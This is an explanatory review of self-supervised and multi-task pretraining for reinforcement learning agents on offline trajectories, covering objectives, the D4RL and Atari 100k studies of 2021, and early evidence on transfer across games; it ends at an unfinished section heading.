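# Self-supervised pretraining of decision-making agents on offline data from many tasks, and how it differs from pretraining on one task

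## Why pretrain decision-making agents, and what the different kinds of pretraining are

Self-supervised pretraining of decision-making agents means training a model on recorded behaviour before giving it a specific task. The recordings show what an agent saw and did in a game, a simulated robot or a real machine. The agent need not have performed well, and the recordings need not include scores. In multi-task pretraining, the recordings come from many environments. Researchers hope that a model trained on all of them will later learn a new task from little data, as a language model trained on a lot of text can learn a new writing task from a few examples. Most early work instead pretrained and tested each agent in a single environment.

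### Decisions as a mathematical problem

The usual description of a decision problem is the Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. For a robot vacuum cleaner, each state in the set $S$ specifies the robot's position, its battery level and which patches of floor are dirty. $A$ is the set of actions, such as driving forward, turning or docking. The transition function $T$ gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state (driving forward over a rug usually works, but the robot sometimes gets stuck). The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, such as +1 for cleaning a patch and −50 for running out of battery. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only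 on the current state and action.

The machine never observes the full state, because it has only a bumper and perhaps a camera. A partially observable Markov decision process models this by adding a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$ and a function $E(o \mid s)$, the probability of observation $o$ in state $s$. Most of the problems relevant here are partially observable, including video games that an agent plays from the screen image.

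A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and the aim is a policy that makes its expected value as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy by trial and error. A task is one decision problem with its own observations, actions, dynamics and reward. If the vacuum cleaner has to map the flat instead of cleaning it, the reward changes, so the task is different, but both tasks belong to one domain because the body and the controls stay the same. A robot arm belongs to another domain, and its actions don't correspond to any of the vacuum cleaner's.

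### The cost of starting from nothing

Most reinforcement learning begins with random network weights, so the agent has to learn everything about its task by trial and error, which takes a lot of experience. DQN, the 2015 system that first learned many Atari video games from the screen alone, used 200 million frames of each game, or about 925 hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares this with the two hours that human testers had. It also calculates that a professional who plays five games a day would need 11,500 years to match the 21 million training games of the board-game program AlphaZero.

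They built EfficientZero to close the gap, and on average it did. With two hours of play per game, it reached a median score of 109% across 26 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the human testers 100%. With that median, almost half the games could still fall below the human score. Four years later, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named a successor of EfficientZero as the state of the art with the same two hours of play. None of the agents that paper compared, all of which work without look-ahead search, beat the human score on more than 11 of the 26 games.

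Hours of play are a crude measure. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) instead counted actions, with 300 people and 90 small video games. People typically learned a game within several hundred actions. The paper defines efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the levels completed per step. By this measure, Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. This is because people generally finish these games within 1,000 actions, when Double DQN is still choosing actions at random.

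In the same study, the difference seems to come from prior knowledge, which people have and Double DQN lacks. The study's own agent, EMPA, starts with a hand-written vocabulary of objects, collisions, pushing, picking up and winning, so it only has to work out which of these rules hold in the game at hand. It stayed within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA's prior knowledge makes the comparison with Double DQN unequal.

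*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people, a Double DQN and a large language model on games of the same family. The 32 people played in a brain scanner. The researchers tuned the Double DQN separately for each game after fixing seven errors in an earlier implementation. The median number of steps before a first win on a level, averaged over games, was 73 for people, 4,657 for Double DQN and 71 for the language model, DeepSeek V3.2. One game, Zelda, accounts for most of the Double DQN figure; on the others, the agent needed roughly four to twenty times as many steps as people did. DeepSeek V3.2, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had no training on these games, and its weights did not change while it played. It received each screen as a text list of coloured objects and their positions, with some general hints about how such games work. It learned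 about as quickly as people did, but the results don't establish that it played better, because the counts leave out levels that a player never solved and the paper's solve rates for the model disagree (65% in the text, 87% in a per-game table).

Other 2026 results are consistent with this. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games that scores players by how many actions they need compared with people. In March 2026, the leading language models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Agents that start from random weights have improved less. In *PlayTrain* (2026), a framework for generating small browser games, two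 standard reinforcement learning algorithms between them reached the average human score on six of eight games. This took 1 million steps on one game and 81 million on another.

As of late 2026, learners that start with knowledge do much better in practice than learners that start with none, and some machines now start with it. Text is one source of that knowledge, but it is awkward for much control work. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2024) write in *Position* that information about physical and virtual worlds comes as low-level detail, whereas language deals in high-level abstractions. Nobody learns from prose how much torque to apply to a knee joint at a given angle. Recorded trajectories contain this kind of detail, which is the reason to pretrain on them.

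### Good scores for the wrong reason

An agent can also master its training environment by learning the wrong thing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested Atari agents trained for 200 million frames on slightly changed versions of their games, mostly designed to be easier. In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, but in one changed version it stands still while the ball flies towards the agent. This would hardly affect a human player, but the agents do badly because they have learned to infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

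Blüml and colleagues tested deep-learning agents on 15 games with one change each. Even IMPALA, the most robust of these agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them. About 130 people, not chosen for gaming skill, practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes and then improved on 13 of the same 15 changed versions. The researchers had picked changes on which most agents failed, so IMPALA's result doesn't estimate how often an arbitrary change would break an agent. IMPALA's average over a wider set of changed games also stayed above the level of expert humans. Still, several of the failures are hard to excuse, including failure on a variant of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, in which all the cars have stopped.

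The Pong case suggests why data from other environments might help. As long as the ball and the opposing paddle move together, the agent earns the same reward whichever one it watches. In data where they move independently, the reward would depend on which one it watched. This is a conjecture that Blüml and colleagues did not test.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and self-supervision

Language models are the standard precedent in this field. During pretraining, a network learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or a word that has been blanked out. This objective is called self-supervised because the text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to supply them. During fine-tuning, the network trains further on a much smaller set of examples of the target task, such as sorting customer complaints by department. Image models go through the same two stages with different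 pretraining objectives. One is a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for matching one view of a photograph to a second view of it, picked out from among other photographs.

In decision-making the counterpart of a text is a trajectory, a recorded sequence of observations and actions, with or without rewards. A fixed set of trajectories is offline data: the learner can study it but cannot add to it by acting. The puzzles carry over quite directly. Write $s_t$ for the state or observation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $\tau_{0:t-1}$ for everything before, and $P_\theta$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the true answer. Then the common objectives include:

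- next-action prediction, with loss $-\log P_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t)$;
- forward dynamics prediction, $-\log P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, or what happens after this action;
- inverse dynamics prediction, $-\log P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$, or which action led from here to there;
- masked prediction, where the network fills in blanked-out parts of a trajectory from the parts around them;
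- contrastive prediction, where it picks the observation that really came next, or a few steps later, out of many wrong ones.

One advantage of training an agent to predict the next state is that it provides more training signal than rewards alone. Ye and colleagues note that a reward is a single number, usually zero in many games, while the internal representation of the next state contains at least a few hundred numbers. They added a forward prediction loss as one of EfficientZero's three changes to its predecessor. Because they used this loss alongside the reward, on the same game and during ordinary training, their results are evidence that the objective helps but don't test it for pretraining.

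Offline data differ from text in that they record actions chosen by a behaviour policy, which may have been anything from a champion player to a random number generator. Liu, Jiao and Zhang (2024), in their survey *Self-supervised Pretraining for Decision Foundation Model*, distinguish six grades of data: expert; near-expert, which is expert play with some noise in the actions; mixed, from snapshots taken throughout an agent's training; weak, from the exploratory play of an expert algorithm; exploratory, from an algorithm designed to explore; and random. How much the grade matters depends on the pretraining objective. A network can learn what each action does from recordings of random play, but learning to predict the next action in them teaches it nothing about which action to choose.

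Fine-tuning reintroduces rewards, because learning to fill in blanks doesn't teach a model which outcomes people want. The target task supplies a little data with rewards or demonstrations, or a chance to act and collect some. The researcher may then retrain all the weights, or freeze the pretrained encoder, the part of the network that turns an observation into a vector, and train only a new policy head on top. Parameter-efficient methods lie in between and add a small number of new weights. The target task will differ somewhat from the recordings, which is called distribution shift, and retraining all the weights to deal with it can erase some of what the model learned in pretraining.

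### Four settings that share a name

In this literature, "pretraining" refers to several rather different kinds of experiment. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into online, offline and generalist pretraining. The generalist class combines models that learned from expert actions or rewards with the goal of learning without either, so it helps to split it.

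| Setting | Where the data come from | Rewards or expert actions in pretraining | Tasks in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-free exploration online | the agent's own actions | none; a curiosity bonus or similar | usually one environment |
| Offline pretraining on one task | fixed recordings | none needed | the target task |
| Multi-task pretraining with rewards or expert actions | fixed recordings | yes | many |
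| Multi-task self-supervised pretraining | fixed recordings | none | many |

In reward-free exploration the agent acts in the environment for a long time without any task, and an intrinsic reward stands in for the missing one. A well-known version pays the agent for surprise:

$$r_t \propto \lVert f(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder and $f$ is a learned forward model, so the reward is large when the agent's prediction is bad. A well-known problem with this reward is that an agent in front of a television showing random noise will watch it forever, because the noise never becomes predictable. A more practical problem is that the agent needs an environment to act in throughout pretraining, which Xie and colleagues find hard to reconcile with training on large and varied datasets.

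In offline pretraining, an agent learns from recorded data without acting in an environment. It first learns a useful representation or a set of reusable behaviours, and learns the policy later. Offline reinforcement learning instead tries to learn a finished policy from the recordings, so it needs a reward on every step, as Xie and colleagues stress. Large real-world datasets seldom have these rewards. When the recordings come from the same task on which the agent will be tested, offline pretraining is called single-task pretraining.

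Methods for pretraining on many tasks differ in whether they use supervision, such as expert behavior or rewards. Gato, a 2022 model that learned games, robot control and captioning with one set of weights, imitated expert episodes. Other models receive the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, as a target. Multi-task self-supervised pretraining uses neither expert episodes nor rewards.

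Self-supervised pretraining is hard to separate from other kinds in practice. Next-action prediction is self-supervised in form, since the trajectory already contains the action, but on expert trajectories it amounts to imitation, with the actions serving as labels. The survey by Liu, Jiao and Zhang lists reward-conditioned action prediction among its self-supervised objectives, although it requires rewards. Under the stricter definition, in which a self-supervised objective uses no rewards or human labels, it belongs in the third row of the table. Classifying a method therefore depends less on its name than on who or what generated the data.

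### What "task-irrelevant" data are

Liu, Jiao and Zhang define their subject as multi-task offline pretraining in which the data are "task-irrelevant and collected from diverse environments". The tasks that come afterwards may differ in dynamics or reward, and may lie in domains "with distinct state or action spaces". They call the procedure pretrain-then-adapt and give it a formal shape. A trajectory is a sequence of time steps, each with up to $N$ kinds of content, or modalities (a camera image, joint positions, an action, perhaps a reward):

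$$\tau = (x_1^1, \dots, x_1^N), \dots, (x_T^1, \dots, x_T^N)$$

Pretraining learns a representation function $g$ that maps trajectories, as vectors of $n$ numbers, to vectors $z$ of $m$ numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. Adaptation then optimises a function $f_\theta(z)$ for the new task. This function may be a policy, an estimate of future reward, a model of the dynamics or a model of the reward. The method relies on $f_\theta$ being easier to learn from $z$ than from the raw observations. Because $g$ is learned before the new task is known, the compression may discard information that the task requires.

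"Task-irrelevant" data are best understood as data that nobody collected for the target task or labelled with its reward. Liu, Jiao and Zhang contrast them with "task-relevant expert demonstrations", which are recordings of someone doing the target task well. The term is unfortunate, because no method could learn anything useful from data that had no bearing on the target task. Task-irrelevant data may share a great deal with that task, such as the same body, similar physics or similar-looking objects. They can also include expert play, since an expert run at one task is task-irrelevant data for another. The survey even allows for downstream tasks that also appear in the pretraining data. It treats these as a test of the representation and unseen tasks as a test of generalisation, so a paper that reports only the first has not shown that its model can handle anything unfamiliar.

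### Compared with what?

A fair test of multi-task pretraining compares it with pretraining on the target task alone, using the same number of recorded steps, the same network size and the same computing time. Suppose a multi-task model, after fine-tuning, learns a new task twice as fast as a network with random weights. This doesn't show that the variety of tasks helped, because pretraining on the target task alone might have done as well or better. Liu, Jiao and Zhang report evidence both for and against an advantage from using other tasks' data, and attribute the unfavorable cases to severe discrepancies between the pretraining tasks.

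"The same effort" can also mean two things. If recordings of the target task are as easy to get as recordings of other tasks, a fair comparison gives both kinds of pretraining the same amount of data. If recordings of the target task are scarce and recordings of other tasks are already available, the useful comparison is between pretraining on the scarce data alone and pretraining on all of it together. Multi-task pretraining can lose the first comparison and still be worth doing if it wins the second.

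*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (Kim, 2026) comes close to the second version. Kim trained networks to predict what happens next in Atari games, using 100,000 recorded steps per game, with either one network for each game or a single network for all 26. The recordings include rewards, so this is related to self-supervised pretraining but not an example of it. At equal network size, the single-game networks predicted better in all four games Kim compared. This is negative transfer, because the joint network had the same data on each game plus data from 25 others. Kim attributes the result to limited capacity, since one network had to cover 26 unrelated games.

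In six of the 26 games, larger single-game networks predicted worse than smaller ones because they overfitted their 100,000 steps of data. Once the joint network was large enough to fit its training data, its predictions did not get worse with size, up to about 1.2 billion parameters. Training on the other games therefore protected it against overfitting, but did not make it better than the single-game networks. Kim measured prediction error only on games in the training data, and did not test whether the joint network would learn a new game faster than an untrained network would.

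## Pretraining within one environment: two studies from 2021

Single-task pretraining is the baseline that multi-task pretraining has to beat, and two studies from 2021 measured how well it works. Yang and Nachum (2021), in *Representation Matters*, compared nine pretraining objectives on simulated running and hopping bodies. Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combined three objectives and tested the combination on Atari games. In the main experiments of both studies, the encoder learns from recordings of one environment and is then used by an agent in that same environment.

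### Recordings of four simulated bodies

Yang and Nachum took their recordings from D4RL, a public collection of data for offline reinforcement learning. They used four bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a half-cheetah (a flat runner with one front leg and one back leg), a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged ant. Each body's only task is to move forwards. The agent observes joint positions and velocities rather than images.

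D4RL offers several data sets for each body, and they differ in the behaviour policy. The expert sets come from a policy that solves the task, the medium sets from a mediocre one. Medium-replay holds what the mediocre policy went through while it was still learning, and medium-expert mixes medium and expert data. To compare bodies, researchers rescale the return:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

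For the walker, a score of 0 corresponds to a return of about 2 and a score of 100 to the expert's return of about 4,592, according to the reference values in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Walker experts in *Minari* (2026), a newer collection, have returns 1.49 times as high, so a score of 100 is not the maximum.

The encoder $\phi$ is a small network with two hidden layers that turns a state into 256 numbers. The half-cheetah's state has only 17 numbers, so the representation is longer than the observation, and any benefit has to come from how the encoder arranges the information rather than from compression.

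After pretraining, the encoder goes into one of three settings:

- **Imitation.** The agent copies expert actions (behavioural cloning) from 10,000 or 25,000 recorded steps, which is about 10 or 25 trajectories. The encoder has trained on the much larger medium or medium-replay set for the same body, with the few expert trajectories mixed in.
- **Offline reinforcement learning.** The agent learns with BRAC, an algorithm that penalises it for straying from the recorded actions. Its data set is the one on which the encoder has trained.
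- **Online reinforcement learning.** The agent acts in the simulator and learns with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. To make this harder, the researchers set a randomly chosen number in the observation to zero, as if a sensor had failed.

Each setting has 16 combinations of recorded data and downstream task. Five random seeds per combination give 240 training runs per objective across all settings. A run starts with 200,000 pretraining steps on batches of 256 short excerpts. The encoder is then frozen, and the policy trains for a million steps.

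In the offline setting, unlike the others, the encoder and the policy learn from the same recordings, so pretraining adds no data. Any gain must come from the extra training objective or from the encoder's additional layers, which a policy that reads the raw state doesn't have.

### Contrastive self-prediction

The objectives that did best mostly share a form that Yang and Nachum call contrastive self-prediction. The network receives part of a short excerpt and predicts another part. Where the missing part is a state, the network doesn't have to produce it, only to pick it out from among other states. The simplest version is temporal contrastive learning (TCL), which matches each state with the one that follows it:

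$$L = -\phi(s_{t+1})^\top W \phi(s_t) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s} \sim \rho}\left[\exp\{\phi(\tilde{s})^\top W \phi(s_t)\}\right]$$

Here $W$ is a trainable matrix and $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the recordings. The product $\phi(s')^\top W \phi(s_t)$ scores how well a state $s'$ fits as the successor of $s_t$. The loss falls when the true successor scores high and rises when random states from the recordings also score high.

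Suppose four states stand in for the whole distribution, and the true successor gets a 2 while the other three get 0. The loss is then $-2 + \log\frac{e^2 + 3}{4}$, or about −1.05. If the encoder maps every state to the same vector, all four get the same number, and the loss is 0 whatever that number is. An encoder that ignores its input therefore always does worse than one that can tell likely successors from unlikely ones. Plain prediction of the next representation lacks this safeguard, because a constant representation can be predicted perfectly.

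For longer excerpts, TCL sums one such loss for each later state, with a separate matrix for each distance in time. A momentum variant takes its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

Yang and Nachum devised attentive contrastive learning (ACL), drawing on the language model BERT. ACL takes an eight-step excerpt of states, actions and rewards, and hides some of these items or swaps them for items from other excerpts. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes the altered sequence. For each masked state, a contrastive loss compares the transformer's output at that position with $\phi(s)$, the encoder's representation of the true state. After pretraining, the researchers discard the transformer and keep only $\phi$. Later work on multi-task pretraining used ACL as a baseline.

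### Gains, failures and the use of rewards

Yang and Nachum report average improvements of 1.5 times in imitation, 2.5 times in offline reinforcement learning and 15% in online reinforcement learning. The gain in imitation is probably the most useful in practice, because it means a large amount of mediocre behaviour can make up for a shortage of expert behaviour.

A factor of 2.5 is easier to achieve over a mediocre learner than over a well-tuned one, and the researchers describe the algorithms without pretraining as mediocre. They used the same regularisation strength and learning rate for BRAC on all four bodies, although the values in the BRAC paper differed between bodies. The benefit of pretraining was also clearer on data sets that contained expert trajectories.

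No objective did best in every setting. ACL did well in imitation, while TCL did well in the two reinforcement learning settings, as did the value prediction network, which predicts the rewards and values that follow from a state and a series of actions. To find out why, Yang and Nachum changed ACL one component at a time. When the transformer received actions and rewards, or had to predict them, imitation got worse and reinforcement learning got better. This may be because an imitator only has to distinguish states in which the expert acts differently, whereas a reinforcement learner also has to estimate how much reward each state leads to.

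The best use of the encoder also depended on the setting. In imitation and offline reinforcement learning, freezing it worked slightly better than training it further. In online reinforcement learning, further training helped on three bodies but badly hurt performance on the ant. Using the contrastive objective as an auxiliary loss while training the policy, with no pretraining, helped a lot online and hurt a lot offline. For the half-cheetah and the ant, this auxiliary loss worked better online than any of the pretrained variants.

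Excerpts of eight steps generally worked better than excerpts of two, even though the earlier steps shouldn't matter in a Markov decision process. Some of the data sets mix several behaviour policies, and a few earlier steps can reveal which policy chose the actions and so what it will probably do next. Yang and Nachum offer this as a likely explanation but did not test it.

The forward model that predicts the next raw state gave disappointing results, and so did two methods that work with future representations. DeepMDP predicts the next representation and the reward, while a bisimulation objective places states close together if they lead to similar rewards and similar futures. In the reinforcement learning settings, training with the raw forward model or DeepMDP consistently diverged until the network output no valid numbers. Bisimulation diverged in some runs, and the published average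 excludes those runs, so it may overstate the method's performance.

This surprised Yang and Nachum, because much of the theory of state abstraction is based on predicting future representations. They tuned these objectives extensively, but the results didn't improve. This is good evidence that the objectives are hard to train, but it doesn't show that information about dynamics is useless to an encoder.

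Several of the nine objectives, including ACL in its default form, also use rewards, so they are not strictly self-supervised. The main finding holds without rewards, at least in offline reinforcement learning and imitation. In offline reinforcement learning, TCL, which uses only states, was competitive even with the best variant of ACL. In imitation, the best variant of ACL received no rewards. The online result is less clear because the best variants there used rewards as input.

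### Atari 100k

Schwarzer and colleagues worked with images and a stricter limit on practice. Their benchmark, Atari 100k, is the 26-game test that Ye and colleagues used for EfficientZero. It allows 100,000 actions per game, each lasting four frames, which amounts to about two hours of play. Scores are again percentages on the scale from random play to the human testers. The selection is fairly favorable to the agents because the games don't require advanced exploration or memory, as Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) point out in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*.

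In this study, the two-hour limit applies only to fine-tuning. The pretraining recordings contain another 3 to 6 million steps per game, 30 to 60 times as much. The study therefore shows how well an agent plays after two hours of practice when its encoder has already trained on several days of recordings of the same game, not that two hours of experience are enough on their own. The fair comparison is with the same network given the same two hours of practice but no recordings.

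The method's name, SGI, stands for its three losses, none of which uses the game's score.

The S is for Self-Predictive Representations (SPR), an earlier method for forward prediction. The encoder turns the current screen into a representation, and a dynamics model rolls it forward through the next $K$ recorded actions. After each action a projection produces a shorter vector $\hat{y}$. Meanwhile a slowly changing copy of the encoder and projection processes the screens that really followed and gives the targets $\tilde{y}$. With $q$ for a learned linear map, the loss is

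$$L_S = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\left(q(\hat{y}_{t+k}),\, \tilde{y}_{t+k}\right)$$

It is lowest when the predicted and the actual representations point in the same direction. Unlike a contrastive loss, it involves no wrong candidates.

The G is for goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. The researchers take the representation of a screen from the next 50 steps or so, blur it with noise and call it a goal $g$. With a probability of 20% they swap in a goal from elsewhere in the batch, so that some goals are far away. The network then learns $Q(s_t, a, g)$, the return that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and afterwards heads for $g$ in the best possible way. The reward is synthetic and measures progress towards the goal. If closeness is

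$$c(z, g) = \exp\left(2\cos(z, g) - 2\right),$$

which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, a step from $z_t$ to $z_{t+1}$ earns $c(z_{t+1}, g) - c(z_t, g)$. (The paper prints these two terms in the opposite order, which would reward the agent for moving away from the goal. This looks like a slip.)

The I stands for inverse dynamics prediction, with loss $-\log P(a_{t+k} \mid \hat{y}_{t+k}, \tilde{y}_{t+k+1})$. The network receives the predicted representation at one step and the target representation at the next, and predicts the action taken between them.

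Pretraining minimises all three losses together. During fine-tuning, the agent learns from the game's score with a version of Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, and keeps only the forward loss alongside the reinforcement learning loss.

### Better recordings, larger networks

The recordings came in four grades, collected separately for each game:

- **Random:** 6 million steps of random play, with each action repeated a random number of times so that the agent gets further from its starting point.
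- **Exploratory:** 6 million steps from a curiosity-driven agent that never saw the score.
- **Weak:** the first million steps from each of five DQN training runs, when the agents were still acting largely at random.
- **Mixed:** 3 million steps from checkpoints spread evenly over a DQN agent's training, or 6 million for the largest network.

The table gives the scores after fine-tuning. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of all runs, ranked by score, which makes it steadier than the median over 26 games.

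| Pretraining data | Encoder | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | medium | 34% | 24% |
| Random, 6 million steps | medium | 33% | 30% |
| Exploratory, 6 million | medium | 46% | 36% |
| Weak, 5 million | medium | 59% | 51% |
| Mixed, 3 million | medium | 68% | 57% |
| Mixed, 3 million | small | 42% | 44% |
| Mixed, 6 million | large | 75% | 75% |

Even pretraining on random play slightly improved the interquartile mean, though not the median. The agents that produced the weak data had a median score of only 3%, slightly below the exploratory agent's 4%, yet pretraining on their play brought the fine-tuned agent to 59%. Learning only to copy those agents could hardly explain that result.

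The pretraining losses don't use the score, but the DQN agents that produced the weak and mixed data were trained to increase it. Schwarzer and colleagues found that fine-tuned performance rises with the amount of reward that the recorded agents collected, with diminishing returns. The choice of recordings therefore brings some information about the task into pretraining. Only the random and exploratory data were collected without using the score. Compared with no pretraining, the interquartile mean rose by 6 points with random data and 12 with exploratory data, but by 27 with weak data and 33 with mixed data. The D4RL recordings raise the same issue, since even a mediocre running agent has usually learned from rewards for running.

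The published confidence intervals also leave out variation between pretraining runs. Because pretraining took one to three days on a graphics processor, Schwarzer and colleagues trained only one encoder per game for each configuration and repeated only the fine-tuning, ten times. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the gap between weak and mixed data is of borderline statistical significance even without this extra variation.

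Network size mattered as much as data. With the small encoder, the three-layer network that DQN used, the pretrained agent's median was 42.3%, barely above the 41.5% of SPR, which is roughly the same agent without pretraining. The medium encoder, a deeper residual network, did worse than the small one when trained from random weights but much better when pretrained. One plausible explanation is that 100,000 steps are too few to train the deeper network from scratch, while several million recorded steps are enough to make use of its capacity. The large encoder, which has about five times as many parameters as the medium one, did best, but it also had twice as many recordings, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of size.

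Some methods compared with SGI let the agent explore each game by itself before fine-tuning. One of them, APT, used 250 million steps per game, about 193 days of play, and reached a median of 47.5%. SGI reached nearly the same median, 46%, with 6 million exploratory steps, or four and a half days of play. Another of these methods, CPT, reached 81% without fine-tuning, but it needed 4 billion steps.

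### Why forward prediction needed company

Schwarzer and colleagues tried every combination of their three losses on the mixed data. Pretraining with forward prediction alone gave the fine-tuned agent a median of 1%, far below the 34% it reached with no pretraining. Goal-conditioned learning alone gave 6%, and the two together gave 3%. Inverse dynamics prediction alone gave 41%.

The cause seems to be the collapse that the contrastive loss prevents. When the researchers measured how similar the representations of different screens were, they found some degree of collapse in every configuration without the inverse loss and none in those with it. If every screen gets the same vector, forward prediction is trivially perfect, and no step brings the agent closer to a goal, so there is nothing to learn about goals either. The inverse loss penalizes this collapse because the action taken between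 two screens can't be inferred from identical vectors.

Once the inverse loss prevented collapse, forward prediction became useful and raised the median from 41% to 63%. Adding the goal-conditioned loss raised it to 68%, but this last gain was not statistically significant when measured by the interquartile mean. The role of the inverse loss makes the results on the simulated bodies less puzzling, because the forward models there also lacked one. They may not have failed for the same reason, though, since several of them diverged, which is a different problem from collapse.

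However, avoiding collapse is not enough to make pretraining help. Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), an earlier contrastive method, produced more varied representations than SGI did, but in the SGI paper's implementation, agents pretrained with ATC scored about the same as agents with no pretraining.

### Behavioural cloning and the learning rate

Behavioural cloning, a simpler objective, came closer to SGI than ATC did. Schwarzer and colleagues pretrained the encoder to predict the recorded agent's next action, using only the mixed data, the one set whose agents played well. Before fine-tuning, the cloned policy played poorly, with a median of 14%, perhaps because the recordings contain both good and bad play. After fine-tuning, it reached a median of 55% and an interquartile mean of 48%. Its gain over no pretraining was about three quarters of SGI's.

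The comparison may be slightly unfair to cloning, because both methods used fine-tuning settings chosen for SGI. So when the recordings show reasonably competent play of the same game, most of the benefit of pretraining doesn't require a model of the dynamics. The study didn't test cloning on random play, where it should be much less useful.

SGI's results depended heavily on the fine-tuning settings. Its median was 43% with a normal learning rate for all weights and 50% with the encoder frozen. The published 68% required a learning rate 100 times lower than normal for the encoder and the dynamics model, and three times lower for the other pretrained weights. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that at a normal learning rate, the first fine-tuning updates damage the encoder before it can be of use, because the agent's estimates of future reward are still mostly wrong. One fine-tuning setting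 can therefore make a pretraining method look nearly worthless, and this may be the reason when a paper reports that a rival method didn't help.

Using the forward loss during fine-tuning improved scores with or without pretraining. The interquartile mean was 14% with neither, 24% with the forward loss alone, 45% with pretraining alone, and 57% with both. Most of the gain thus came from pretraining on the recordings, but an agent without them can still get part of it by predicting its own future while it learns.

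### What came after

Later methods have beaten the results of both studies. On Atari 100k, Ye and colleagues passed SGI within months, and *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the median score to 129%, both without pretraining. On D4RL, the leading methods are now complete offline reinforcement learning algorithms. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents one that set new records on seven data sets from D4RL and a similar benchmark.

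Later agents have surpassed the scores from these studies, but similar objectives are still in use. BBF, a strong agent from 2023 that starts from random weights, uses the SPR loss alongside reinforcement learning. So does the ensemble version that Feigenbaum and colleagues built from it, which has an interquartile mean of 96%. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) pretrains without rewards and tests on D4RL. Like BBF, it combines the prediction of future representations with another objective, in this case next-action prediction.

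Pretraining on the same environment doesn't always help, either. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several encoders on simulated robot arms. On average, encoders pretrained by imitation, by a time-contrastive method or on general images did no better than an encoder trained from scratch. Pretraining with offline reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, did help. The gains from 2021 show that reward-free pretraining can work on a fixed set of recordings from the same task, but they don't show that it usually works.

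### Beyond the one environment

Yang and Nachum never moved an encoder from one body to another or trained one on two bodies at once. They list multi-task learning and transfer among the downstream problems for possible future work. Their encoders would have needed changes to work on a different body, because an ant's list of joint positions and velocities is longer than a half-cheetah's.

In an appendix, Schwarzer and colleagues tested pretraining on several games at once. They sorted Atari games into five groups of four that look and play somewhat alike. One group has *Space Invaders* and three other shooting games, and another has *Ms. Pac-Man* and three other chase games. They pretrained an encoder on 750,000 frames from each game in a group, fine-tuned it on one of those games, and compared it with an encoder pretrained only on that game's 750,000 frames. The multi-game encoder saw the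 same recordings of the target game plus those of the other three, so this comparison should be the most favorable one for multi-task pretraining.

Adding the group's data lowered scores in nine of the 11 games tested. The score in *Crazy Climber* fell from about 52,000 to 22,000, though the drop was small in some other games. *Kung Fu Master* stayed level, and only *Kangaroo* improved, from 489 to 994. Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that Atari may be a poor place to look for transfer, because even small differences in rules and visual cues can hinder it.

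The main experiments used a fixed number of pretraining steps regardless of dataset size. If the same was true here, the group encoder spent only a quarter of its training on the target game, and some of the lost points may be due to less training on that game rather than interference from the others.

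## Why early work stayed within one task, and what a second task changes

Schwarzer and colleagues pretrained an encoder on four games at once, but they put the result in an appendix. Most work at the time treated each game separately. A year later, Xie and colleagues surveyed online and offline pretraining and described it as "generally restricted to a single modality and single environment". The practice goes back at least to *Loss is its own Reward* (2016), a study of self-supervised pretraining on Atari that measured the gain in each game separately.

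Xie and colleagues observe that early work stayed within one task, and Liu, Jiao and Zhang say the same in their later survey, but neither paper explains why. Researchers mention some likely causes in passing, and others are inferences from how they built their experiments.

### Likely causes of the habit

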